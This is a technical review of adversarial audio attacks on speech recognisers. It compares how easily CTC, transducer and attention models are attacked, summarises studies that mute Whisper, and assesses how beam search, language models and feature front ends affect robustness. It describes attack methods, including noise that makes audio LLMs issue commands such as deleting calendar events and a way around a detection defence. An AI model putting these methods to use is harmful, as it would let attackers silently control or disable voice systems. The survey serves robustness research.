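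| Target | Noise | Attention | Transducer | CTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thank you" | added | 98.74% (−0.6 dB) | 1.85% (6.0 dB) | 0% (6.0 dB) |
| "thank you" | placed before | 99.92% (−23.5 dB) | 35.65% (−0.2 dB) | 0% (−0.3 dB) |
| empty transcript | added | 99.35% (−7.7 dB) | 14.66% (6.0 dB) | 3.28% (6.0 dB) |
| empty transcript | placed before | 99.54% (−30.9 dB) | 41.18% (−3.5 dB) | 1.26% (−4.7 dB) |

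The order of the three models is the same in every row, and also on the more difficult test set.

The noise added to attack the transducer and CTC models peaked at about twice the level of the speech, which seems to be the loudest the audio format allows. In a separate run, Lu and colleagues lowered the limit on the noise from 32,768 to 4,000, and the peak distortion was −12.25 dB. The original limit is 18.3 dB higher, so noise that reached it would have a peak distortion of 6.0 dB, which matches the table. The attention model gave an empty transcript when the noise used only about 1.4% of the available range.

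These levels aren't the quietest that would work, because the optimisation didn't reward quiet perturbations, but they show that the success rates understate the gap between attention and the transducer. With the noise placed before the speech and an empty target, attack success on the transducer fell from 41.18% to 28.63% at −12 dB and to 3.32% at −18 dB. Attacks on the attention model succeeded almost every time at −31 dB.

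### Ending the transcript or labelling every frame

The empty transcript is the simplest case for seeing why the decoders differ. An attention decoder outputs it by choosing the end marker first, so its probability has one factor:

P(empty | x) = P(end marker | x)

In CTC and the transducer, only one alignment gives an empty transcript, the one with a blank at every encoder vector. The probabilities are

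CTC: P(empty | x) = ∏ₜ P(blank | hₜ)

transducer: P(empty | x) = ∏ₜ P(blank | hₜ, no tokens so far)

Suppose noise is added to the first four seconds of a ten-second recording, and the remaining six seconds contain 15 words, each a single token. If a CTC model still gives the blank a probability of only 0.05 at each of those words, the probability of an empty transcript is at most 0.05¹⁵, or about 3 in 10²⁰, even if the noise works perfectly in the first four seconds. With an attention decoder, an end marker probability of 0.6 at the first step is enough to produce an empty transcript, however many words follow.

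To output "thank you", the attention decoder must produce at least two more tokens before the end marker. Lu and colleagues found that its attention weights for one attacked recording were concentrated on the opening, where the noise was. They also report that the learned perturbations contain sounds resembling the target phrase, so a recogniser might reasonably transcribe such loud noise as "thank you". The attention model's more serious error is omitting everything the speaker says afterwards.

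CTC has no such shortcut, because the clean speech after the noise still provides evidence for the spoken words. The noise can affect the later vectors through the encoder, but in this experiment the effect was almost never strong enough to suppress the output from all of them.

### Recordings longer than the noise

If this explanation is right, added noise should work much better on recordings that it covers completely. Lu and colleagues plotted attack success against recording length for the transducer with the empty target. Success dropped sharply for recordings longer than four seconds, which fits this explanation. They did not publish the same plot for CTC.

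How much of each recording the noise covered cannot fully explain the CTC results. More than a quarter of the recordings in the cleaner test set last between two and four seconds, so the noise covered them completely. Yet the CTC model returned an empty transcript for only 3.28% of all recordings, and never returned "thank you".

The way the perturbation was optimised may explain some of this. The training set holds 960 hours of speech in recordings that average about 12 seconds, so the noise covers only a third of a typical one. Every word outside the noise adds to the CTC loss. Long recordings therefore drive much of the optimisation, although the attack has little chance of succeeding on them, and this may weaken it on short recordings where it could have succeeded.

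Universal perturbations work on DeepSpeech 2, another CTC recogniser, when the attacker computes them from clips of two to four seconds and applies them to clips of the same length. Lu and colleagues conclude that targeted universal attacks exist for attention models and transducers but not for CTC. Their experiment supports this only for four-second noises optimised on recordings that were mostly longer.

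### What the transducer carries forward

When noise was placed before the speech, more than a third of the attacks on the transducer succeeded, many more than when noise was added to the speech itself. For the empty target, the success rate was roughly the same at all recording lengths. CTC resisted this attack better. Noise placed before the speech leaves every spoken frame clean, so clean frames alone were not enough to protect the transducer.

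Lu and colleagues hypothesise that the noise puts the transducer's decoder into a bad state, which it then carries into the speech, so the alignment fails. This would explain why the length of the recording hardly matters, but they did not test the hypothesis.

The hypothesis is easier to apply to "thank you" than to the empty target. After the noise has produced "thank you", the prediction network's state reflects those words, which may make the blank more probable. With an empty transcript, there are no earlier tokens, so the prediction network begins the speech in the same state as in an ordinary recording. The noise must first act through the encoder, changing the vectors for the opening words enough that the model outputs blanks there.

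The prediction network could still prolong the failure. If the model misses the first few words, the encoder's vectors come from the middle of the sentence while the prediction network is still at the beginning. This combination would be rare in training, so the model might keep outputting blanks. A CTC model cannot get stuck in this way because its predictions do not depend on its earlier output. A researcher could test whether the prediction network is responsible by resetting or replacing its state when the noise ends and checking whether the transcript recovers.

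### The effect of four seconds of silence

Some of the difference between the models existed before any attack. Lu and colleagues also added four seconds of complete silence to the start of each recording and measured the ordinary word error rate.

| Model | WER, original recording | WER after four seconds of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4.9% | 11.9% |
| Transducer | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| CTC | 3.6% | 3.6% |

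The models rank in the same order as they do under attack. The attention model was already the least accurate of the three, and silence more than doubled its errors. It may therefore be vulnerable to noise placed before the speech partly because it struggles with unusual openings in general. Training on recordings that start with long pauses might reduce that difficulty, but nobody has tested whether it would also make the attack harder.

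Silence explains only part of the result, though. The attention model still got most words right with silence, but almost none under the attack. Adding noise to the speech, without putting anything in front of it, still succeeded on 98.74% of recordings when the target was "thank you".

### Why the ranking reverses

A perturbation made for one utterance is normally as long as the recording, so the attacker can correct wrong CTC labels wherever they occur. With an attention decoder, one wrong token can cause errors in the rest of the target transcription.

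The attention decoder is easier to attack than CTC when the noise covers only the start of the speech or comes before it. CTC still has to label the clean speech, which the attacker cannot change. The attention decoder can output a short target and stop, and its dependence on earlier tokens barely hinders the attack when there are only two or three of them. Attention models can therefore be harder or easier to attack than CTC, depending on where the noise is placed.

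The explanation is plausible, but only the per-utterance attacker can fit the noise to the speaker's words, so the published experiments change both this and coverage at once. Testing a per-utterance perturbation confined to the first four seconds of a long recording would separate the two effects. If coverage causes the reversal, CTC should be hard to attack there too, even though the attacker knows the recording.

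The order changed again when Lu and colleagues ran an untargeted universal attack. On the cleaner test set, the attack degraded CTC the most, with a ground-truth WER of 106.1%, compared with 87.5% for the transducer and 76.0% for the attention model.

This ranking is weak evidence of which model is easiest to disrupt, because the attention model's low WER mainly reflects an untargeted attack that was far from the best available. That attack was designed to maximise errors but gave a WER of only 76.0%. The perturbation aimed at an empty transcript succeeded on over 99% of recordings and must have given a WER close to 100%, since an empty transcript deletes every spoken word.

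### Only short targets work everywhere

Lu and colleagues compared all three models on just two targets, both very short. They tried longer targets only against the attention model, with the noise placed before the speech.

| Target | Words | Success rate, cleaner test set |
|---|---|---|
| "hello" | 1 | 99.77% |
| "thank you" | 2 | 99.92% |
| "carpe diem" | 2 | 95.69% |
| "to be or not to be" | 6 | 66.87% |
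| the same line, continued to "the question" | 10 | 1.57% |
| a sentence about Sisyphus | 26 | 0% |

Rare words also made the attack harder. "Carpe diem" and "thank you" are both two words long, but the perturbation for "carpe diem" was about 12 dB louder and still succeeded less often.

To output a ten-word target, the decoder has to get every word right and then stop, whatever speech follows, and each extra token is another chance for the spoken words to interfere. Lack of time does not explain the drop to 1.57%, since a person can say ten words in four seconds at a normal pace. Qin and colleagues' per-utterance attack made a Lingvo attention model output whole sentences every time, because the attacker could fit the noise to each recording. The universal attack is very good at making an attention model leave speech out but much worse at replacing it with a long sentence.

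### Making Whisper stop at the first token

The same weakness appears in Whisper, a later attention encoder-decoder with much more varied training data. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) placed a 0.64-second noise before the speech and optimised it to make the decoder's first token the end marker. They limited every sample of the noise to 0.02, where 1 is the loudest possible. The noise is therefore about as loud as the one that silenced Lu and colleagues' attention model, but only about a sixth as long.

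A separate noise, placed before the speech, was optimised for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny (the smallest) to medium. On LibriSpeech recordings not used in the optimisation, between 97.8% and 99.7% of transcripts came out empty, depending on the model. Random noise in the same position had no such effect, so an unusual opening alone doesn't explain the result.

Raina and colleagues also measured how much small changes in each part of the audio affected the probability of the first token. For the tiny model, the average effect in successful attacks was 835 for the noise and 4.8 for the speech. In failed attacks, it was 101 for the noise and 192 for the speech. As in the earlier attention model, a successful attack makes the opening noise dominate the decision.

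Most of the recordings on which the attack failed were long. On the tiny model, their normal transcripts averaged 74.6 words, compared with 17.8 for the recordings on which it succeeded. Even when it failed, the attack cut the transcript to 11.0 words on average, and nearly all the errors were deletions. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, so the words that survived in the longest recordings may have been in a second window, which had no noise at its start.

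The same noises also worked on talks, television broadcasts and short crowdsourced recordings, with a success rate of at least 92.4% for every model. They worked less reliably when Raina and colleagues had the multilingual models translate speech from other languages into English. On the medium model, the noise silenced 50.7% of German recordings but only 10.5% of French ones. Both the language and the task had changed, so either could explain the drop.

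A follow-up, *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025), found that the noise can be even quieter. The attack on two small English-only models remained effective with the noise limited to about 0.005, a quarter of the original limit, and at that level about 0.4 seconds of noise was enough. Placing the noise at the very start worked better than inserting it up to a second later, which fits the idea that the attack depends on the decoder's first decision.

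Wong and Shen also tried a less strict objective that rewards an end marker at any of the first few positions. At the limit of 0.005, this raised the share of empty transcripts on the tiny model from 80.4% to 97.9%. On the small model the share fell from 94.8% to 22.5%, but the optimisation had not converged. Most of their results come from single runs, so small differences between settings may be due to chance. A noise computed for one of the two models never silenced the other. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, weakened the attack, but they tested it only against noises computed without the filter.

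An opening noise can also change what an attention decoder does with the rest of the speech. *Controlling Whisper* (Raina and Gales, 2024) made the medium Whisper model translate French recordings into English when it was set to transcribe them. With a noise of about five seconds and practically no limit on loudness, the output was almost always English. With a quiet noise of 0.64 seconds, a language detector gave the output an average probability of 42.9% of being English. The model usually either translated a recording or transcribed it in French, and rarely mixed the two, as one would expect if the noise mainly affects a choice at the start of decoding.

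These Whisper experiments confirm that early ending is not limited to one small attention model trained on audiobooks. None of them included a CTC model or a transducer, so they cannot show how a transducer with comparable training would behave.

### The missing per-utterance comparison

Two searches of arXiv and one of the web found no targeted per-utterance attack on a transducer, but they were not exhaustive, so such an attack may exist. Without one, we cannot rank transducers against CTC and attention decoders in the per-utterance setting. We also cannot infer their rank from the universal experiment, because the order of CTC and attention decoders reverses between the two settings.

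How easily a transducer can be attacked probably depends on how much its prediction network influences the output. The decoder must pass through every frame, as in CTC, and a per-utterance perturbation can alter every frame. The attack should be about as easy as on CTC if the prediction network has little influence. If its influence is strong, a wrong early token could disturb later ones and slow the attack, as with an attention decoder. Open-source toolkits such as NeMo, ESPnet and SpeechBrain support transducers, so testing this would not require a new recogniser.

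Newer comparisons do not necessarily cover more designs. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests five models, all attention encoder-decoders, and its attacks have no target sentence.

The closest result concerns streaming, a common use of transducers, in which the recogniser transcribes while the person is still speaking and can use little later audio. In *Chunking Defense for Adversarial Attacks on ASR*, Shao, Villalba and colleagues attacked a streaming Conformer with a CTC output. They ran 500 steps of targeted PGD on each of 100 LibriSpeech recordings, using target sentences about as long as the originals. The target WER was 70.83% with a peak limit of 0.01 and 18.98% with a limit of 0.1.

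Restricting the recogniser to 0.16 seconds of later audio raised the target WER at the higher limit from 18.98% to 61.11%, because the attacker had computed the perturbations for a model that used the whole recording. When the attacker applied the same restriction while computing them, the WER fell to 20.37%. The restriction therefore gave this CTC model little protection against an attacker who knew about it. A streaming transducer also has a prediction network, whose effect on a per-utterance attack remains unmeasured.

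## Do beam search and language models make attacks harder?

Beam search and external language models can disrupt an attack computed without them, but there is little evidence that they stop an attacker who accounts for them. A language model has even helped the attacker when the target transcript was an ordinary English sentence.

### Three changes to the decoder

Beam search on its own leaves every score as it was and only compares more candidates than greedy decoding does.

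A decoder can use an external language model's scores during the search, where they affect which partial transcripts the decoder keeps, or afterwards, where they can only reorder the finished list of candidates. The second method is called rescoring. If a perturbation has pushed the original sentence off the list, rescoring can't bring it back, but a language model used during the search might have kept it there.

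In both cases, the combined score of a transcript y is

score(y) = log P(y | x) + β · log P_LM(y)

where P_LM is the language model's probability for the words and β is its weight. (Many decoders also add a bonus for length, because each extra word lowers P_LM.)

### The weight at which a target loses

Suppose an attack makes the target "open evil dot com" about 400 times as probable as the original sentence based on the sound alone, a lead of 6 in natural log probability. The target is an unusual phrase, so the language model scores the original 12 higher on the same scale.

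| Transcript | log P(y \| x) | log P_LM(y) | Score at β = 0.3 | Score at β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| please call my sister tonight | −10 | −22 | −16.6 | −27.6 |
| open evil dot com | −4 | −34 | −14.2 | −31.2 |

The two scores are equal when 12β = 6, so the target scores higher only when the weight β is below 0.5. In general, this threshold is the target's acoustic lead divided by its language model deficit.

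At a weight of 0.8, an attacker can either continue the optimisation, with louder noise if necessary, until the acoustic lead exceeds 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, or choose a more fluent target. If "open the front door" has a language model score of −25 and the same acoustic score of −4, its deficit is only 3 and it wins at any weight below 2. A target that is more fluent than the original sentence gains from the language model at every weight.

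Late in an attack on a recogniser that outputs letters, however, the target's closest rival may be a misspelling of the target, such as "open the frunt door", rather than the original sentence. If the misspelling scores 1 higher than the target on the sound but 9 lower in the language model, any language-model weight above 0.11 makes the recogniser output the target. The same language model can therefore hinder the attack early on, by favouring the original sentence, and help it later, by correcting the target's spelling.

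### Attacks built for greedy decoding

The quieter recordings that Carlini and Wagner made with the alignment-based loss often missed the exact target under beam search. This happens because the loss drops to zero once the desired label is the most probable at every frame, even narrowly, whereas beam search adds up the probabilities of the alignments that give the same text. In the earlier example with two positions, the blank is the most probable label at both, so an attacker who wants an empty transcript has a loss of zero and succeeds under greedy decoding. But the alignments that collapse to "a" have a higher total probability, so beam search outputs "a".

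The recordings made with the CTC loss did not depend on greedy decoding in this way, because the CTC loss sums over all alignments of the target. They were 7 dB louder, but that difference does not isolate the effect of beam search, because the quieter attack also started from a finished perturbation and weighted each character separately. Requiring the desired label to lead by a clear margin at each frame might have made the quieter attack survive beam search while adding less than 7 dB, but Carlini and Wagner report no such test.

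*Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) describes DeepSpeech as typically using a beam of 500 candidates, which makes its decoding more robust, but uses greedy decoding instead to match Carlini and Wagner. Success rates measured with greedy decoding apply to a less robust decoder than the one DeepSpeech normally uses.

With an attention decoder, beam search can make an attack succeed where greedy decoding would fail. In the earlier example, greedy decoding chose "please", with a probability of 0.5, over the target's first token, "open", with 0.45. A beam of two keeps both, and because the later target tokens were almost certain, the complete target has a probability of 0.43. The original sentence is more probable than that only if everything after "please" has a combined probability above 0.86.

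### A joint model with and without a language model

*Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, by Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues, also tested the joint CTC/attention model with an external language model. The single-step attack had no target sentence and was meant to make the output differ from the recogniser's own transcript of the clean recording.

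For the attention decoder, Kürzinger and colleagues computed the loss over short windows of the transcript. Each window covered four tokens and started two tokens after the previous one. They scaled the gradients of all windows to the same size before adding them up, then changed every feature by 0.3 in the direction given by the sign of the sum. The windows concentrate the disturbance on a few tokens at a time, which can be enough to derail what the attention decoder writes next. For the CTC output, they used the sign of the ordinary CTC gradient. A mixing weight ξ combined the two perturbations:

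d = (1 − ξ) · d_att + ξ · d_CTC

The comparison of the versions used two sentences produced by speech synthesis. The figures are character error rates, which count wrong letters the way WER counts wrong words.

| Sentence | CTC only | Attention only | Both, ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Peter Piper" tongue twister | 41.3% | 54.3% | 34.8% |
| A sentence about a present | 36.4% | 50.0% | 31.8% |

The combined attack did the least damage to both sentences, but this is weak evidence that two outputs protect each other. With equal weights, the two perturbations cancel wherever their signs differ, so part of the recording stays unchanged. Adding the gradients first and taking the sign afterwards would have kept the full strength everywhere. (The attention-only attack on the second sentence also used one fixed window of three tokens instead of moving windows.)

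On the full test set of recorded talks, Kürzinger and colleagues used only the attention-based attack. The language model was a recurrent network with a weight of 1.0. The table gives word error rates measured against the ground-truth transcripts.

| Training | Decoding | Ordinary speech | Under attack | White noise, 5 dB SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | attention | 22.8% | 89.1% | 78.8% |
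| Standard | attention + CTC | 18.6% | 89.9% | 68.3% |
| Standard | attention + CTC + language model | 18.3% | 92.2% | 72.7% |
| With attention-based attacks | attention | 19.6% | 63.3% | 74.4% |
| With attention-based attacks | attention + CTC | 16.9% | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| With attention-based attacks | attention + CTC + language model | 16.9% | 58.3% | 68.0% |
| With combined attacks | attention | 19.8% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
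| With combined attacks | attention + CTC | 16.5% | 58.6% | 65.8% |
| With combined attacks | attention + CTC + language model | 16.6% | 59.9% | 69.2% |

Adding the language model made all three models slightly worse under attack, by 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points. It did more harm in loud white noise (3.0 to 4.4 points), so the effect is not specific to adversarial recordings. Kürzinger and colleagues attribute the harm to the language model's high weight, which lets it override what little the recogniser still gets right. Consistent with this explanation, the standard model's character error rate under attack rose from 86.1% to 98.5% when they added the language model. Replacing an almost correct word with a completely different one leaves the number of word errors unchanged but adds many wrong letters.

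Adversarial training had a much larger effect than any decoding setting. Training ran for ten epochs (passes through the data), and from the sixth onwards each batch had a 5% chance of having attacked copies added to it. When decoding used CTC and the language model, the WER under attack was 58.3% or 59.9% after adversarial training, compared with 92.2% for the standard model. Training on combined attacks was not clearly better than training on attention-based ones.

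It is uncertain how much of the improvement comes from adversarial training. The two adversarially trained models have 14 million parameters and the standard one has 50 million, and there was no small model with standard training for comparison. All three also seem to have been tested on the same attacked recordings, so for at least two of them the perturbations were computed on a different network.

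### How a language model can raise the error rate

*Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (2021) also tests an attack meant only to disrupt recognition, against a version of DeepSpeech with and without its standard language model. A network takes the last two seconds of speech and predicts a perturbation for speech half a second ahead, so the attack can be used during a live conversation. The perturbation at each sample is limited relative to the loudest sample of the speech.

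| Disturbance | Limit | WER without → with language model | Character error rate without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.3% → 9.6% | 3.6% → 3.2% |
| Random noise | 0.05 | 28.4% → 17.9% | 12.0% → 4.1% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 47.1% → 30.7% | 23.3% → 6.9% |
| Real-time attack | 0.008 | 80.2% → 87.6% | 51.4% → 49.0% |
| PGD with the whole recording known | 0.008 | 100.9% → 100.5% | 68.4% → 67.9% |

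The language model removed over a third of the word errors caused by random noise. It made almost no difference to PGD, and it raised the WER under the real-time attack. The transcripts show that the WER rose because the language model split non-existent words into two real ones. If DeepSpeech transcribes "sister" as "sistur", that is one error. If the language model changes this to "sis tour", the transcript has a wrong word and an extra one, although it is no less useful. The character error rate fell slightly, which also suggests that the rise in WER overstates the harm.

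A language model can help a real-time attacker more directly, by predicting the speaker's next words. Xie and colleagues gave a large language model the transcript of the speech so far and used its predictions to prepare the perturbation. At an SNR of 20 dB, the strongest version of their attack raised the recogniser's WER from 2% to over 35%, about three times the damage of the best earlier streaming attack.

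None of these results shows whether a language model makes it harder to make a recogniser output a chosen sentence. An attack that only aims to disrupt recognition succeeds with any wrong transcript, so the language model would have to recover the spoken words to stop it. It would only have to change one word of the chosen sentence to stop a targeted attack.

### Fluent targets gain from the language model

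Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, tested targeted attacks. They computed perturbations for 85 LibriSpeech recordings, at an average SNR of 30 dB, using the combined CTC losses of two recognisers, and used a third recogniser to decide which perturbation to keep. They then gave the same files to nine CTC recognisers, with and without an n-gram language model, which predicts each word from the few words before it. The attack's loss had no language model term.

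The measure is one minus the target WER, so a transcript with most of the target's words gets partial credit.

| Recogniser | Used to make the attack? | Without language model | With language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-Large, more pretraining data | yes | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| HuBERT-Large | yes | 77.3% | 87.2% |
| HuBERT-XLarge | no | 63.9% | 80.9% |
| Data2Vec-Large | no | 56.9% | 66.0% |
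| UniSpeech-Sat-Base | no | 39.5% | 50.4% |

The language model brought the output closer to the attacker's sentence on all nine recognisers, by 8 to 17 percentage points. Only the decoder changed, so this is the clearest evidence on whether a language model makes attacks harder.

The targets were ordinary sentences from LibriSpeech, such as "Now go I can't keep my eyes open". Olivier and colleagues explain that the recognisers often produced such a target with a few mistakes, which the language model corrected. Their conclusion that language models are a liability rather than a defence is too general, because they tested only fluent targets. By their own reasoning, a recogniser that favours ordinary English should be harder to push towards other text, such as the lorem-ipsum targets that Das and Chau used. How much the language model helps the attacker may also depend on the use of CTC.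 CTC recognisers output each character without taking earlier ones into account, so they leave spelling mistakes that a language model can easily repair. An attention decoder already takes earlier tokens into account, so adding a language model may help the attacker less.

### Attackers who know the decoder

A white-box attacker also knows the language model. The simplest way to account for it is to leave the loss unchanged and run the full decoder, including the language model, every few steps. The optimisation stops only when the decoder outputs the target. The attack on Kaldi had to succeed with a language model from the start, because hybrid systems always decode with one.

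The attacker can also put the combined score into the loss. Let z be the best-scoring rival of the target y′ in the current beam, and κ a safety margin:

ℓ = max( score(z) − score(y′) + κ, 0 )

The language model scores of z and y′ depend only on the words, so the perturbation does not affect them and the attacker needs to differentiate only the acoustic scores. In the "open evil dot com" example with β = 0.8, the language model puts the target at a fixed disadvantage of 9.6. The best rival can change during the attack, so the attacker has to repeat the search periodically. Beam search and the language model therefore make the attack slower and probably louder, but they do not block it.

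Pizarro and colleagues show that an attacker can get around a step that has no gradient. Their defence runs a recogniser at three numerical precisions and raises an alarm if the transcripts differ. The attacker cannot differentiate this comparison because it happens after decoding. Pizarro and colleagues instead minimised the average loss on the target transcript over the three precisions, which makes all three transcripts agree. Every attack on their German CTC models succeeded within 1,000 steps. The noise was only slightly louder than in the ordinary attack, with a segmental SNR of 17.4 to 18.8 dB compared with 19.0 to 20.0 dB.

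When an adversarial recording fails against a language model that its maker did not consider, the failure is therefore poor evidence that the recogniser is robust. The attack might have worked if the acoustic model had favoured the target phrase by slightly more.

### When the decoder is a large language model

Some newer recognisers cannot run without their language model. An encoder turns the speech into vectors, and a large language model takes these vectors with a written instruction, such as "Transcribe the speech", and generates the transcript. Qwen2-Audio, for example, combines the encoder of Whisper large-v3 with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-7B. A single network computes the whole probability, so there is no language-model weight β to set to zero.

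In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) used gradients through all of Qwen2-Audio to optimise noise that would make it output one of three phrases, including "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". They tested noises of two and four seconds with peak limits of 0.01 and 0.1, where 1 is the loudest possible sample. For all twelve combinations of phrase, length and limit, the model produced the exact phrase in each of ten random samplings of its output.

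This shows that a large language model does not block the gradient, but the test was easy because the targets were short and the noise was the only input, with no speech to override and no written instruction. Sadasivan and colleagues did not attack the same encoder paired with a different decoder, so their result can't show whether the large language model made the attack harder or easier.

The effect of beam search is better documented. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) began recordings with noises like those that made Whisper return an empty transcript. They tested each noise on Qwen2-Audio and on Granite-Speech, which has an 8-billion-parameter language model, with greedy decoding and with a beam of five. The table gives the share of LibriSpeech recordings with an empty transcript.

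| Length of noise | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

Beam search more than halved the success of the 3.2-second noise on Granite-Speech but made no difference on Qwen2-Audio. Ma and colleagues point to Granite-Speech's default length penalty, which favours longer transcripts. A common form of this penalty divides a transcript's log-probability by its number of tokens. If the end marker has a probability of 0.8 at the first step, the empty transcript scores −0.22. A 20-token transcript with a total probability of 0.05 scores −3.0 / 20 = −0.15, so beam search selects it, although it is sixteen times less probable. Greedy decoding would have chosen the end marker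 at the first step and returned the empty transcript.

The protection is therefore a side effect of a rule about length, and it applies to attacks meant to silence the model. Those attacks mostly failed with beam search, but they would still have served an attacker who wanted to disrupt transcription. With the 3.2-second noise and beam search, Granite-Speech had a WER of 58.4%, compared with 3.3% without an attack, and it sometimes repeated phrases.

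*Never Stop Speaking* (2026) describes an attack that keeps speech language models from ending their output. With greedy decoding, it succeeded in 84 to 86% of cases on three models, including Qwen2-Audio. Results with random sampling were similar.

### The experiment nobody has reported

The main comparisons of CTC and attention don't include an external language model. Olivier and Raj used none, and Das and Chau's decoding score combined only the CTC and attention outputs. Leaving it out may matter more for CTC, which has no other way to take earlier words into account. A language model could make CTC even easier to attack than attention when the target sentence is fluent, but could narrow the gap between them when the target is unnatural.

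Studies that do include language models also change other things. Of the four designs that Pizarro and colleagues attacked in 2026, only the Transformer with attention used an external language model. It was still easier to attack than CTC, so the language model clearly did not provide strong protection. But the Transformer also had a different encoder and decoder.

Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022), in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, compared English and German versions of DeepSpeech. Carlini and Wagner's attack usually needed fewer steps and quieter noise on the German system. The English system's n-gram language model was built from 220 million sentences and the German one from 8 million, but the English recogniser was also trained on about six times as much speech and had roughly half the word error rate. Markert and colleagues did not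 vary the language models separately, so the larger language model may not be what made the English system harder to attack.

An incomplete search of arXiv for work up to 2026 found only the three on/off tests described above. The attacker did not take the external language model into account in any of them, and none involved a recogniser with a large language model as its decoder. A better test would attack one recogniser at several values of β, check success with the complete decoder, and measure how loud the noise must be to produce fluent targets and unnatural ones. For a recogniser like Qwen2-Audio, which has no β, the closest equivalent would be to train a CTC output and a small attention decoder on the same encoder, then attack both of them and the original decoder.

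## Does the feature front end change the difficulty?

The choice of features can change how loud an attack has to be. *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR* (Shah and Raj, 2024) found that after the usual features of one recogniser design were replaced, the same attack needed noise almost 13 dB louder, although it was tried on only ten recordings. The usual features offer little protection once the attacker computes gradients through them.

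### From samples to log-mel features and MFCCs

Most recognisers take either log-mel features, as Whisper does, or mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) as input. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (2021) describes MFCCs as the input of DeepSpeech. MFCCs are computed in the same way as log-mel features, with one more step. The table shows the steps for a 25-millisecond frame of 400 samples, with typical sizes.

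| Step | Values afterwards | What it discards | How the gradient passes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window that fades the frame in and out | 400 | very little, because frames overlap | multiply by the same window values |
| Fourier transform | 257 complex numbers | nothing | apply the coefficients in reverse |
| Squared magnitude | 257 | phase (where in its cycle each wave starts) | multiply by twice the real and imaginary parts |
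| Mel filters | 80 | small differences in frequency | share each filter's gradient among its frequencies |
| Logarithm | 80 | nothing | divide by the filter's energy |
| Cosine transform (MFCCs only) | often 13 | fine ripples in the spectrum | apply the coefficients in reverse |

A mel filter adds up the energy in one band of frequencies. The bands follow the mel scale, a rough model of how people hear pitch:

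mel(f) = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f / 700)

Going from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 units on this scale, while going from 7,000 to 7,100 Hz covers only about 15. Filters near the top are therefore roughly nine times as wide in hertz as those near the bottom. The cosine transform then expresses the 80 logarithms as a sum of slow and fast waves. Keeping only the slow waves preserves the broad shape of the spectrum, which distinguishes most speech sounds.

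If X(k) is the Fourier value at frequency k and M(m, k) is the weight of that frequency in filter m, the log-mel feature is

f(m) = log E(m), with E(m) = Σₖ M(m, k) · |X(k)|²

The network passes back a gradient g(m) for each feature, and the gradient for the energy at frequency k is

Σₘ g(m) · M(m, k) / E(m)

No step in the feature front end prevents back-propagation. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech through its front end, and Schönherr and colleagues did the same with Kaldi, although *Did you hear that?* (2018) still called back-propagation through the MFCC layer a hurdle.

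One second of audio has 16,000 samples but only about 8,000 log-mel values, or 1,300 MFCCs. A change to the audio that leaves the features the same can't affect the transcript, and its gradient is zero, so the attacker adds no noise there. The remaining values are still enough for an attack, because the features must be able to represent any sentence someone might say. *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* (2022) found that attacks noticeably change the energy at high frequencies, where MFCCs have low resolution by design. The wide filters at these frequencies blur the exact frequency of the noise but still measure its energy.

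### Learned front ends

A learned front end replaces some or all of the fixed steps with trainable layers. SincNet learns only the cut-off frequencies of its filters, while LEAF also learns the pooling, compression and normalisation (*Learning neural audio features without supervision*, 2022). wav2vec 2.0 applies a stack of convolutions directly to the waveform. *End-to-End Speech Recognition From the Raw Waveform* (2018) reported the first learned filters to beat a strong mel-filter baseline in large-vocabulary recognition of clean speech.

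Developers train these layers by gradient descent, so an attacker can use their gradients too. Unlike log-mel features, a learned front end isn't designed to discard phase or inaudible sound, and may keep them if they help recognition. That could make it easier to attack, but one search found no tests of attacks on learned front ends in speech recognition. The 2022 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* called for research on whether attacks work better on waveforms than on features such as MFCCs. The earlier comparisons that include wav2vec 2.0 don't isolate the effect of the front end.

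*LEAF* (2021) found that its learned front end was more robust to random noise than mel filters on a set of single spoken commands, but resistance to random noise is a poor guide to resistance to attacks. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) found that random noise with a peak limit of 0.01 raised Whisper's WER from 5.25% to 5.60%, while PGD with the same limit raised it to 82.09%.

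### Why single-step attacks failed on DeepSpeech

A front end could make attacks harder in three ways, which need different tests:

- It could block the gradient (gradient masking). A better estimate of the gradient would then undo the protection.
- It could remove the perturbation before the network reads the audio. The test is whether an attacker who includes the front end in the optimisation can find a perturbation that survives.
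- It could pass on only audible sound, so that attacks may still work but people notice them.

Carlini and Wagner's results with FGSM, a single-step attack, may be relevant to the idea of blocked gradients. They could not make DeepSpeech produce a chosen sentence with FGSM, although their iterative attack always succeeded. To see why, they measured the CTC loss along two straight lines from the original recording, one in the FGSM direction and the other towards an adversarial recording they had already found. The loss at first fell faster in the FGSM direction, but it soon levelled off. They attribute the failure to the non-linearity of the MFCC computation together with the many steps of the recurrent LSTM layers.

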